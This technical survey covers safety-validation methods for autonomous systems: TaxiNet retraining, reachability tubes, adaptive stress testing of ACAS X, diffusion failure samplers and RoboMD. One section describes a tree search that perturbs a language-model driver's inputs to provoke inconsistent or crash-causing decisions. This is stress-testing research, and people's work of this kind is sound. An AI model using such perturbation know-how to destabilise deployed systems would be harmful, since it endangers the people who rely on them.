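The test also does not rule out a repair outside the network. A steering rule that averaged several estimates might tolerate an occasional bad one. But the existing rule worked when its inputs were right, and the team then retrained the network.

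### Seven networks compared

They first tried the simplest remedy, a new training set drawn from the same Scenic program that had exposed the failures. It was the same size as the original and had one image per scenario. For one variant, they drew the scenarios by Halton sampling instead of at random. For another, they trained a specialised network with extra images from the places where the aircraft still did badly.

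The team also tried adding to the generic training set instead of replacing it. They trained the generic network further on its old images plus 20% more. The extra images were either random, taken near the intersection, or drawn from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned.

| Network | Training images | Runs that met the relaxed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's recipe | 55.2% |
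| Generic | new random set | 82% |
| Halton | new evenly spread set | 83% |
| Specialised | new set, weighted towards weak spots | 86% |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more random images | 85% |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more from the learned failures | 82% |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more from the intersection | 73% |

The share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 3.9% with the generic network, 0.6% with the Halton network and 0.5% with the specialised one. The Halton network's score was steady through the day under every type of cloud. The generic set covered every hour and every kind of sky but did not target shadows. It was still enough to remove the afternoon failures, so the repair did not depend on the shadow experiment that explained them.

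Neither the generic nor the Halton network handled the intersection well, however, so the team used their diagnosis to choose training images for a specialised network. They drew half of the images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth, and 35% from the first 400 m, where the retrained networks were also weak. With this training the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

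However, the specialised network did worse than both the generic and the Halton networks away from the intersection. Its overall pass rate could still rise, because a run can have a smaller margin and still pass. The training set had stayed the same size, so the share of images from the long stretch between 400 and 1,200 m fell from 40% to 10%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might avoid this trade-off.

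Targeted repairs can make a network worse. Further training with extra intersection images left the network at 73%, nine points worse than before, while the same number of random images made it three points better. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. A one-point gap, such as the one between the generic and Halton networks, could be chance even with 4,000 runs each, and retraining with the same recipe might also shift the result. The researchers call a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

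### Cross-entropy sampling

The "learned failures" in the table came from cross-entropy sampling, an active method, which means that it uses the scores of earlier runs to choose later ones. It gradually changes the distribution that the scenarios come from:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current distribution and run them.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest scores.
3. Fit a new distribution to the scenarios of those runs.
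4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, and repeat.

Suppose the only parameter is the starting distance along the runway, divided into ten stretches of 200 m. At first, a run has a 10% chance of starting in each stretch. Of the ten worst runs out of 100, eight started between 1,400 and 1,600 m, one in the stretch just before that and one at the beginning of the runway. The new probabilities for these three stretches are 80%, 10% and 10%, so most of the next batch will start near the intersection.

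The method takes its name from the third step, which chooses each stretch's new probability pᵢ to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of the kept runs in stretch i. With a separate probability for each stretch, the minimum is at pᵢ = qᵢ, so the new probabilities are just the shares. Developers often blend the new distribution with the old one, because otherwise a stretch with no bad runs in one small batch would get probability zero and never be sampled again.

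Fremont and colleagues applied the method to the generic network, starting from the original Scenic program. After about 1,200 runs, the distribution assigned roughly 79% of the probability to the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 m, 16% to the 200 m before it, 5% to the first 200 m of the runway, and about 1% to the rest. The earlier plots had shown the worst performance in the same three stretches, but the search found them without anyone having to inspect the plots.

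A developer can sample as many similar failures as they want from the resulting distribution. It shows where failures concentrate, but not how often they occur in use. In the simple version above, unlike in RoCUS, the original distribution only sets the starting point, and its influence fades as the search narrows.

A simple sampler that keeps a separate distribution for each parameter can also handle combinations of conditions poorly. The original TaxiNet did badly at 8 am under stratus and at 2 pm under a clear sky. The sampler would learn to favour both hours and both skies, so it would also draw clear skies at 8 am and stratus at 2 pm, where the network did better.

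### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Chakraborty and Bansal, whose indoor robot appeared earlier, also studied the taxiing task. They computed the set of all starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway (the backward reachable tube) rather than sampling whole runs.

The state x has three parts: the cross-track error c, the distance along the runway and the heading error. The aircraft moves at a constant 5 m/s, and a run fails if |c| reaches 10 m, the edge of the runway. The tube is

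{ x : the run that starts at x reaches |c| ≥ 10 m at some moment between 0 and T }

where T is the length of time considered. Some states belong to the tube however good the controller is. An aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 20° outwards moves sideways at about 1.7 m/s, so it crosses the edge in roughly 0.6 seconds unless it turns very sharply.

Computing the tube normally requires a formula for the steering in every state, which a controller that steers by camera does not have. Chakraborty and Bansal used simulated images instead:

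1. Lay a grid over the states, with 101 values for each of the three parts, or about 1.03 million states in all.
2. For each state, render the camera image in X-Plane, feed it to the network and record the steering command.
3. Give each state the value l(x) = 10 − |c|, its distance from the edge.
4. Step backwards in time. At each step, set V(x, t) = min { l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }, where x′ is the state that the recorded steering leads to after the short time Δt.
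5. Collect the states whose final value is zero or less. They form the tube.

(The researchers' software solves the continuous-time version of the fourth step, a partial differential equation.) The final value is the robustness score of the run that starts at x, under the specification "stay on the runway". The method therefore scores a run from every state on the grid without simulating any run in full. This saves time because many runs pass through the same states, and each state's image has to be rendered only once.

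The whole calculation took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a separate run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. A developer who only wants to find a failure could simulate random runs instead. One failure described below turned up once in every 145 random runs on average, which takes less than 15 minutes of computing at six seconds a run. The tube, by contrast, shows the whole region of failures, so a developer can see where the region bulges and compare it between morning and night.

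### Markings that look like a centreline

To separate the network's mistakes from unavoidable failures, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an ideal network that always estimates the state correctly. Fremont and colleagues made the same substitution, but here it covered every starting state at once. The real tube contained the ideal one and extended beyond it, especially near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and pointing away from the centreline, little of the runway is in the camera's view and the network's estimates are poor. The real tube was also larger on the right than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left side.

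For aircraft starting at the 110 m position, the morning tube was oddly large on the right. The researchers simulated a run from there and found that the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. When they covered the marking in the images with a patch of the runway's colour, the aircraft completed its run from the same start.

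At this position the tube was smaller at 9 pm, although they had expected night to be worse. The marking was too dark for the network to confuse it with anything. To check this, they blended the brightly lit morning marking into the night image to varying degrees, leaving the rest unchanged. The error in the estimated position shrank as the marking got dimmer.

Darkness helped in some places but caused failures in others. At 190 m, aircraft near the left edge succeeded in the morning but failed at night, because the network could not detect the centreline in the dark. Comparing only the overall pass rates for day and night would have combined these opposite effects.

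Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) had already proved, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, that the Stanford network used in the reachability studies keeps the aircraft on the runway. They trained a second network to generate runway images for any position and heading, joined it to the controller and verified the combination. The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and the generator learned from a single 200 m stretch of runway. If the misleading marking does not appear in that stretch, the proof does not cover it. Researchers are still studying how closely such image models match real camera images, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) checks its own model against held-out images on the same taxiing task.

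### Using the tube to prevent failures

Every image in a tube comes with an automatic label, safe or unsafe. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a classifier on 240,000 such images to raise an alarm during a run. They also tried a simpler method, labelling an image unsafe whenever the network's estimate was far off, but it did not work well because large errors were harmless in some states and small errors took the aircraft off the runway in others.

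When the alarm sounds, the aircraft slows slightly and keeps slowing until the images look safe again. In one test case this reduced the tube from 25.75% of the states to 18.24%. Some of the reduction may come from departures that were delayed rather than prevented, because the tube counts only departures within eight seconds and a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the edge. The alarm also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which were not in its training images.

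Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, retrained the taxiing network itself on images from the tube. They kept the original training images and repeated the failure images often enough to have an effect. Retraining shrank the tube by 20%, but the gain was uneven, as with Fremont and colleagues' specialised network. On a runway at another airport, the retrained network failed from some states that the original had handled, and it still failed where another runway merged from the right.

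### Do the studies disagree about the shadow?

The 2024 study also compared times of day and kinds of weather, for which the researchers replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates the tube. The evening tube resembled the morning one. The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening images, but the researchers wrote that it "does not significantly affect" the controller. Clouds made little difference either, although Fremont and colleagues had found that both mattered a great deal.

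The time of day may be part of the explanation. The failures that led Fremont and colleagues to the shadow occurred between 2 and 3 pm, and the reachability studies did not test the early afternoon. Gupta and colleagues, in the earlier version of the reachability work, give the evening condition as 5 pm. By then the sun is lower and in a different part of the sky, so the shadow is longer and falls elsewhere in the picture.

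The two groups also defined failure differently. Fremont and colleagues counted an aircraft as failing if it was more than 1.5 m from the centreline at any time between the tenth second and the thirtieth. Chakraborty and colleagues counted only aircraft that left the runway within the first ten seconds. If a shadow pulled an aircraft 4 m to one side, the first study would count a failure and the second would not. This could matter a lot, since about four fifths of the failing runs in the original 4,000 never left the runway.

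Finally, the network was different. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the Stanford system as "based on Boeing's TaxiNet" and lists simplifications that made it easier to verify. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) crop each camera image, turn it grey and divide it into 128 boxes of 256 pixels. They reduce each box to the average of its 16 brightest pixels and shift the whole picture to a fixed average brightness. Their network has only 32 units in its hidden layers. An industrial taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes the full colour image and has about 100 layers, although that paper does not name the manufacturer.

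Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the small effect of clouds to this averaging. It could also explain the shadow. A shaded box keeps almost the same value if a sixteenth of it stays in sunlight. A stripe of bright paint that covers a sixteenth of a box makes the whole box look white. The averaging would therefore hide many shadows and exaggerate the markings at the side of the runway, which fits both reachability findings. None of the studies tested this directly.

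The best evidence that the network matters comes from a check Julian and colleagues made before their main experiments. They ran the small network 100 times under each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. Twenty seconds into each run, the aircraft was within 1.015 m of the centreline. If one of the four conditions was a clear sky, about 17 of the clear-sky runs fell in the hour when Boeing's network did badly. However, the starting positions were easier, at most 5 m off the centreline and 20° off course, and the measurement covers only one moment of each run.

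The studies therefore do not contradict each other, but they do not show which of their differences explains the result. To find out, someone could run both networks from the same starting positions on a clear afternoon, with and without shadows, and score every run against the 1.5 m specification.

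## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the likeliest collision

In the TaxiNet tests, six parameters drawn at the start defined each scenario. But many failures depend on what happens during the run. Two aircraft may collide only if one turns at the wrong moment and the other starts descending a few seconds later. If a simulator draws three random numbers per aircraft every second, a 50-second encounter contains 300 of them, and almost every combination is harmless. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable combination that causes a failure.

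*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS.

For ACAS X, developers wrote down a probabilistic model of encounters and a penalty for each bad outcome, and a computer used optimisation to find the best advice for each situation. Although ACAS X was not learned from data, AST works on it as it would on a neural network, because AST treats the controller as a black box. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program, and the researchers could not read its internal state.

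### A reward for likely failures

AST adds a second agent to the simulation. At each step this agent picks the disturbances, the random influences on the run, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other road users. In the ACAS X tests they were the manoeuvres pilots make of their own accord. A statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US air traffic gave the probability density p(x | s) of a disturbance x in state s. The agent looks for the disturbances that achieve

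max ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

A failure here was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, from these rewards:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end
- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest

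Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying densities, so the total reward rises with the likelihood of the whole run. The bonus has to be large enough that any failing run earns more reward than any safe one. The term −d guides the search before it has found a failure, as the robustness score does in falsification. But a worse failure earns no extra reward, so once the agent can cause a collision, it spends the rest of the search looking for a more likely one.

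If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, a disturbance of x standard deviations has a log density of −x²/2 plus a constant. Say one failure requires four disturbances of 1.5 standard deviations, which together lower the path's log density by 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5. Another requires a single disturbance of 4 standard deviations, which lowers it by 4²/2 = 8. The path with four moderate disturbances is therefore e^(8 − 4.5) ≈ 33 times as likely as the path with one extreme disturbance.

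### Searching through random seeds

The agent could choose the simulator's seed, a number that determines what a random number generator produces, but could not set the pilots' manoeuvres directly. A list of seeds, one for each second, replays a run exactly, so the search can return to any moment of an encounter without reading the hidden state.

Lee and colleagues used a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the seed lists it has tried:

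1. Start at the beginning of the encounter.
2. At a moment that the search has visited N times, draw a new random seed if it has tried fewer than 0.5·N^0.85 there. After 100 visits, this allows about 25 seeds.
3. Otherwise reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is how often the search has used it, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
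4. On reaching a moment that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Update Q for every seed along the path, keep the run if it is the best so far, and start again.

Each two-aircraft encounter got 2,000 such runs. The method needs very little from the simulator, but it cannot improve a near miss through small changes, as the random walk in RoCUS can, because seeds with similar values do not produce similar flight paths. It can only keep the seeds that worked and draw others.

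### The collisions and their patterns

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The researchers also searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft flew from evenly spaced points on a circle towards its centre, and found a near collision in 25.

The starting positions already made a conflict likely and the agent then steered towards one, so these numbers are not accident rates. In nearly six million random encounters, a later prototype had a near collision about 1.7 times per 10,000 encounters. The 82 searches that found nothing do not show that the encounters they covered were safe.

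The researchers sorted the failures by hand. Several depended on the pilot's reaction time, which the simulator set at five seconds for the first advisory and three for later ones. In one encounter, ACAS X told the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but too late. Other collisions involved tight turns, pilots who at first did the opposite of the advice, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly accelerated up or down towards another. Most had more than one contributing factor.

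The three-aircraft tests exposed a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some of the failures, all three aircraft got contradictory messages, received identical instructions and kept converging. The ACAS X and TCAS developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. The flaw fits the stricter definition of a systematic failure because only a design change would remove it.

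The evidence for the reaction-time pattern is weaker. It comes from reading plots of individual encounters, and the study reports no reruns with a shorter delay. The designers could guard against sudden manoeuvres by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then raise more unnecessary alerts, which they were trying to reduce.

### Running two systems side by side

A developer who replaces one system with another wants to know about failures that only the new one has. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators at once, one with the new system and one with the old, and feeds both the same seeds. The reward has these parts:

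- R_E if the new system fails, or −d₁ if it does not
- −R_E if the old system fails, or +d₂ if it does not
- the log densities of the disturbances in both simulators

The agent therefore searches for likely encounters in which the new system fails but the old one keeps the aircraft well apart. The tree search needs no changes because it treats the pair as one large simulator.

The comparison also helps with diagnosis. If TCAS avoids a collision from the same starting position, the collision was avoidable, and the advice that ACAS X gave becomes the main suspected cause. This is similar to the test in which Fremont and colleagues gave TaxiNet's steering rule the true position of the aircraft, but it is less tightly controlled. Once the two systems give different advice, the aircraft are in different states and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres.

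Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each position. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. These runs came from 10 starting positions for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which are more informative counts because runs from the same position may be near-copies.

In many of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft turned while climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid needless alarms, which leaves less time in such encounters. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice around when the aircraft crossed in altitude. Because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft could cross three times before they met. The researchers suggest that TCAS's cruder estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed contributed, but they did not test this by giving TCAS a better estimate. The results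 became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### One failure, found many times

Suppose the office robot sometimes hits glass doors, sometimes cabinets and occasionally a ladder. If the likeliest collision is with a glass door, a search that works perfectly will return a glass door every time. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) call this the main drawback of AST and similar methods in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Lee and colleagues partly got around it by starting from many different positions, which a developer with a single starting position cannot do.

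The likeliest path can also mislead a developer about which kind of failure is most common. In the Gaussian example, the path with four disturbances of 1.5 was 33 times likelier than the path with one disturbance of 4. But larger disturbances would presumably cause the same failures. The chance that all four disturbances are at least 1.5 is about 1 in 50,000, while the chance that the single one is at least 4 is about 1 in 32,000. The single-disturbance failure is therefore more common, even though its likeliest path is less likely.

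*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), which briefly describes the basic method, points out that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to single paths. It doesn't limit the total probability of a failure mode, which may contain a great many paths.

### The failure distribution

Both problems go away if the developer looks at all the failures, weighted by how likely they are. Write x for a whole series of disturbances, f(x) for the trajectory it leads to and ρ for the robustness score. The failure distribution is

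p\*(x) ∝ 1[ρ(f(x)) ≤ r_fail] · p(x)

The first factor is 1 if the score is at or below the failure threshold r_fail and 0 otherwise, so safe runs have zero weight. Failures keep the relative weights they had under the disturbance model p(x). AST looks for the highest point of this distribution, while a sampler draws from all of it, so a failure mode that accounts for a fifth of failures should make up about a fifth of the sample.

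Metropolis-Hastings sampling, the random walk in RoCUS, can draw from such a distribution in principle, but it may take a long time to find a first failure and then miss the other failure modes. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* starts several walks from different places and guides them with gradients, so it needs a simulator that provides them. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses AST to find a likely failure and starts the walk there. A walk that starts in one failure mode may still stay in it, and the method was tested on two simple problems.

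### Learning to generate failures

Delecki and colleagues' method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a neural network to produce failures directly. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove, in small steps, the random noise that the training program has added to examples. It can then turn pure noise into a new example, as image generators do. In DiFS the examples are series of disturbances, and the user can request a series that leads to a particular robustness score.

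At first there are few or no failures to learn from, so the training approaches them gradually:

1. Draw 10,000 series from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the network on the series and their scores.
2. Set a threshold at the median score (for the hardest problem, at the score that separates off the lowest 30%).
3. Request new series with scores spread evenly between the threshold and the failure level. Simulate them to find their true scores.
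4. Lower the threshold to the median, or the 30% mark, of the new scores. Add the new series to the collection and retrain on the low-scoring part of it.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Cross-entropy sampling, which the TaxiNet study used, is just as gradual, but it typically fits only one or two bell curves to each batch. A diffusion model can represent several separate groups with complicated shapes. A weakness of DiFS is that its training doesn't use the disturbance model p(x) after the first batch. It relies on the network having learned which series are likely at each score, and errors could build up from one round to the next. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the samples keep the right proportions.

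The researchers did this on five problems: a two-dimensional toy problem, a pendulum that had to stay upright, a car that had to cross an intersection, a lander that had to touch down on its pad, and an F-16 autopilot that had to pull out of a dive. None of the controllers was learned. The F-16 problem had six sensor errors at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers per run.

For each problem they collected 1,000 true failures by random simulation. The lander failed only about once in 1.8 million runs, so it needed two billion simulations, which would have taken 520 days on one processor core. They then drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other true failure, and used it for two measures.

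Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated sample in their neighbourhood. Density reflects how many of these neighbourhoods a typical generated sample falls into, so it is high when the samples lie where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. The failure rate is the share of generated samples that fail.

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
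| Lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | none | none | 0.00 |
| Lander | AST | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| F-16 | AST | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

The lander results support the objection to AST, since more than nine in ten of its samples were failures but they came near only 3% of the true ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AST was never meant to reproduce a whole distribution. Low coverage also doesn't necessarily mean that AST missed a failure mode. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate groups among the F-16 failures and found none, so AST's samples must have missed most of the variety within a single group. AST's five training runs also varied so much that some of them probably found almost no failures.

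The lander's sampled disturbances formed two groups when projected from 400 dimensions onto a plane. In each group, the sensor error stayed roughly constant throughout the descent and made the lander drift to one side.

### An intersection with four entrances

DiFS learns failures from one fixed starting state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by also giving the network the starting positions and speeds. In the simulation, a car with a noisy sensor enters an intersection from the south while a second car arrives from any of the four directions. Both cars follow hand-written rules. The group, which includes three of the DiFS researchers, trained a separate model for each direction and compared each with cross-entropy sampling. In each pair below, the diffusion model comes first.

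| Second car from | Failures per million random runs | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| West | 22 | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 92 | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |

In the east, the diffusion model's collisions were more typical of the true ones than those from cross-entropy sampling (a density of 0.89 against 0.64). Cross-entropy sampling produced too many collisions of two kinds that rarely occur. The diffusion model did worse in the north. After 90 hours of training, it produced failures there at little more than a third of the rate of cross-entropy sampling, and only about six times the rate of random simulation. In the west, it had better coverage than cross-entropy sampling, but more than half of the true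 failures still had no generated failure nearby.

Wang and colleagues attribute the northern result to a trade-off between coverage and failure rate, because a model that generates many kinds of failure will also generate some samples that fall just short of failure. This may be true in the north, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in the south the model combined by far its highest failure rate with good coverage, and in the west both were low.

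The original objection also applied to a later study of the same intersection, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025). The researchers tried to train one model on all the directions together, but failures from the north were so frequent that they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the others. The researchers then went back to training a separate model for each direction.

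Even a perfect sampler would have this problem to some degree. If the second car were equally likely to come from each direction, the random-run figures imply that about 87% of collisions would involve a car from the north, and about two in 1,000 samples from the combined failure distribution would involve one from the south. Those proportions are right for estimating risk, but a developer who wants to see every failure mode has to split up the scenarios beforehand, and that requires knowing which divisions matter.

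### A language model as the driver

Koren and colleagues had already described how to apply AST to a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. More recently, *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) applied it to large language models acting as drivers. The model reads a description of the traffic on a simulated highway and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

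Their search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes the description step by step. It can remove a sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, take away worked examples or switch between instructions to drive cautiously and aggressively. After each change, the driving model answers five times. The reward is

r = U(after the change) − U(before the change)

where U measures how undesirable the five answers are. One version of U rises with the disagreement among them: it is zero if all five are the same and high if they are spread over several actions. Another version uses the simulator's own penalty for bad driving, so that the search can find actions that lead to crashes.

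The researchers had first altered descriptions by hand and found that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its decisions less often than a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The tree search automates this work, although the savings are modest at this scale. Each moment has only 240 possible combinations of changes, and the researchers estimate that trying them all for 20 moments could cost more than $100.

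Unlike the ACAS X tests, this search makes successive edits to one description instead of stepping through a drive, so it tests single decisions and does not follow an error through the closed loop. Its reward also contains no probabilities. The reward is the same whether the search removes the speed reading or the lane reading, even if one sensor is far less reliable, so the search finds bad conditions without regard to how likely they are. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for the less likely sensor failures.

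### Likely according to the disturbance model

Such a penalty needs a disturbance model, so "likely" means likely under whatever model is supplied. In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues judged the collisions after sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the effect of traffic warnings. The real system gives pilots these warnings well before its first instruction, and a warned pilot is less likely to blunder into the other aircraft.

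Wang and colleagues set the noise level so that the car would fail often enough to study, rather than taking it from a real sensor. The density and coverage figures measure how well the diffusion model reproduces failures under that noise, and the failures of a car with a real sensor might be distributed differently.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that rare events are especially sensitive to such choices. If the true standard deviation of a disturbance is 25% larger than the assumed one, values at least four assumed standard deviations above the mean occur about 22 times as often as the model predicts.

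The probability of a failure also depends on whether errors persist. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. Four independent errors of at least 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction have a probability of about 1 in 50,000. But if a badly fitted sensor causes one error that lasts for all four steps, the probability is about 1 in 15. The lander's failures came from persistent errors like this. A model that draws a new error at every step makes these failures look extremely rare, but a single miscalibrated instrument could cause a failure on every descent of a real lander.

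## RoboMD: searching for the changes that break robot-arm policies

In adaptive stress testing, every disturbance was a number with a probability attached. A search could make a gust slightly stronger and check whether the aircraft came closer to a collision. The changes that make a learned robot arm fail are often harder to quantify. A manipulation policy, which moves an arm and gripper in response to camera images, may lift a cube from a grey table every time but miss it on a red table or under a green lamp. A search can't make small adjustments to a change such as replacing a milk carton with bread, and there is no data comparable to aircraft radar records for estimating how often such a change occurs.

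Developers can't reliably guess which changes will break a policy. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. A developer might have expected the person to cause more trouble.

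In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a second agent to look for changes that make a manipulation policy fail. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They first posted the work in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Picking changes from a list

In the simpler form of RoboMD, the agent takes an image of the scene as input and picks a change from a fixed list. The simulator applies the change, the manipulation policy attempts its task, and the agent receives a reward if the policy fails. For a policy that lifts a cube, the list had 21 entries: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting.

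With only 21 changes, a developer could skip the agent and run the policy 50 times under each, about a thousand simulations in all. A search could save work when changes are combined, because the same list yields 7,500 different scenes if each of the six features may also stay as it was.

After training, the agent gives each change a probability

π(a | s) = exp(f_a(s)) / Σ exp(f_a′(s))

where f_a(s) is the agent's score for change a in scene s, and the sum runs over the whole list. The researchers read these probabilities as the likelihood of failure. They are useful for putting changes in order, but they are not failure rates, because they always add up to 1. If two table colours break the policy every time and nothing else does, each gets a probability of about a half. If nothing on the list breaks the policy, the 21 probabilities still add up to 1.

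### A map of pictures and words

A list also covers only the changes someone put on it. The current form of RoboMD therefore places changes in a continuous space, where it can make predictions about an untried change from nearby ones.

Each training example consists of a picture of the changed scene, a sentence describing the change (such as "Change the can color to red"), and a label for whether the policy succeeded. One network turns the picture into 512 numbers. A second network encodes the sentence and is taken from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. A small third network merges the two outputs into a single point, called an embedding.

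The training has two aims. The first is to predict the label, with the usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the recorded outcome, 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability that it is 1. The second objective, a contrastive loss, pulls matching examples together and pushes non-matching ones apart.

The researchers measured how similar the embeddings of different changes were and compared the results with an ideal in which each change resembles only itself. The mean squared error from this ideal was 0.18 with pictures, words and both losses, 0.62 without the words, and 0.84 without the contrastive loss.

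This is an odd ideal for a method that has to generalise, because if every change were equally unlike every other, an untried change would have no informative neighbours. The method can use other tables to make a prediction for a black table only if they lie near it, or at least if the tables that cause failures lie apart from those that don't. The accuracy on untried changes, given below, is therefore better evidence for the map than this score.

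### Searching without running the robot

Once the map exists, the search needs no further runs of the manipulation policy. One step goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a point in the space.
2. The program finds the nearest labelled point, say the one for a can of Fanta.
3. It looks up what happened in the stored run with the Fanta.
4. It rewards the agent if that run failed and penalises it if the run succeeded.

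The reward in an earlier version of the paper is

- C_f / (1 + d) − k·N after a failure
- −C_s / (T·(1 + d)) after a success

where d is proportional to the distance to the nearest labelled point, N counts how often in a row the agent has made the same choice, and T is the number of steps in a run. C_f, C_s and k are constants. Suppose C_f is 10 and k is 1. A proposal exactly on a known failure earns 10 while N is zero, and one at d = 4 earns 2. If the agent keeps returning to the same failure until N reaches 5, the reward falls from 10 to 5, which pushes it to look elsewhere.

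The current version describes the map as a potential field, in which failures attract the agent and successes repel it. Its analysis relies on an established result in reinforcement learning. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. Over a long search, these added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they can speed up learning without changing which strategy is best.

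The proof, however, sets Φ equal to the embedding, which is a list of numbers. A reward is a single number, so the proof needs a further step that converts the embedding into one. The analysis also shows that a bonus for uncertainty would concentrate the search on the boundary between success and failure, but only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70% of the changes given a 70% chance of causing failure do cause it. Calibration is hard to check with few labelled runs, especially for unfamiliar changes.

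A more practical limit is that the agent cannot discover a failure unlike anything in the data, because the second step takes every reward from a stored run. If a blue carton makes the gripper slip but all the labelled points around it are successes, the search will steer away from it. The training data already come with a classifier that predicts failure, so it would be useful to know how much the reinforcement learner improves on ranking changes by that classifier's output or by the label of the nearest known point.

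### Ranking a change that nobody has tried

To assess a new change without running a robot, the developer supplies a picture and a description, and the program computes the embedding. The agent's choices in the continuous space follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and a change ranks as more likely to cause failure if the curve is higher at its point. If one change lies one standard deviation from the centre and another lies two, the first has a density e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as high. This ratio measures how much more likely the agent is to choose a point near the first change than near the second, not how much more likely the first change is to cause failure.

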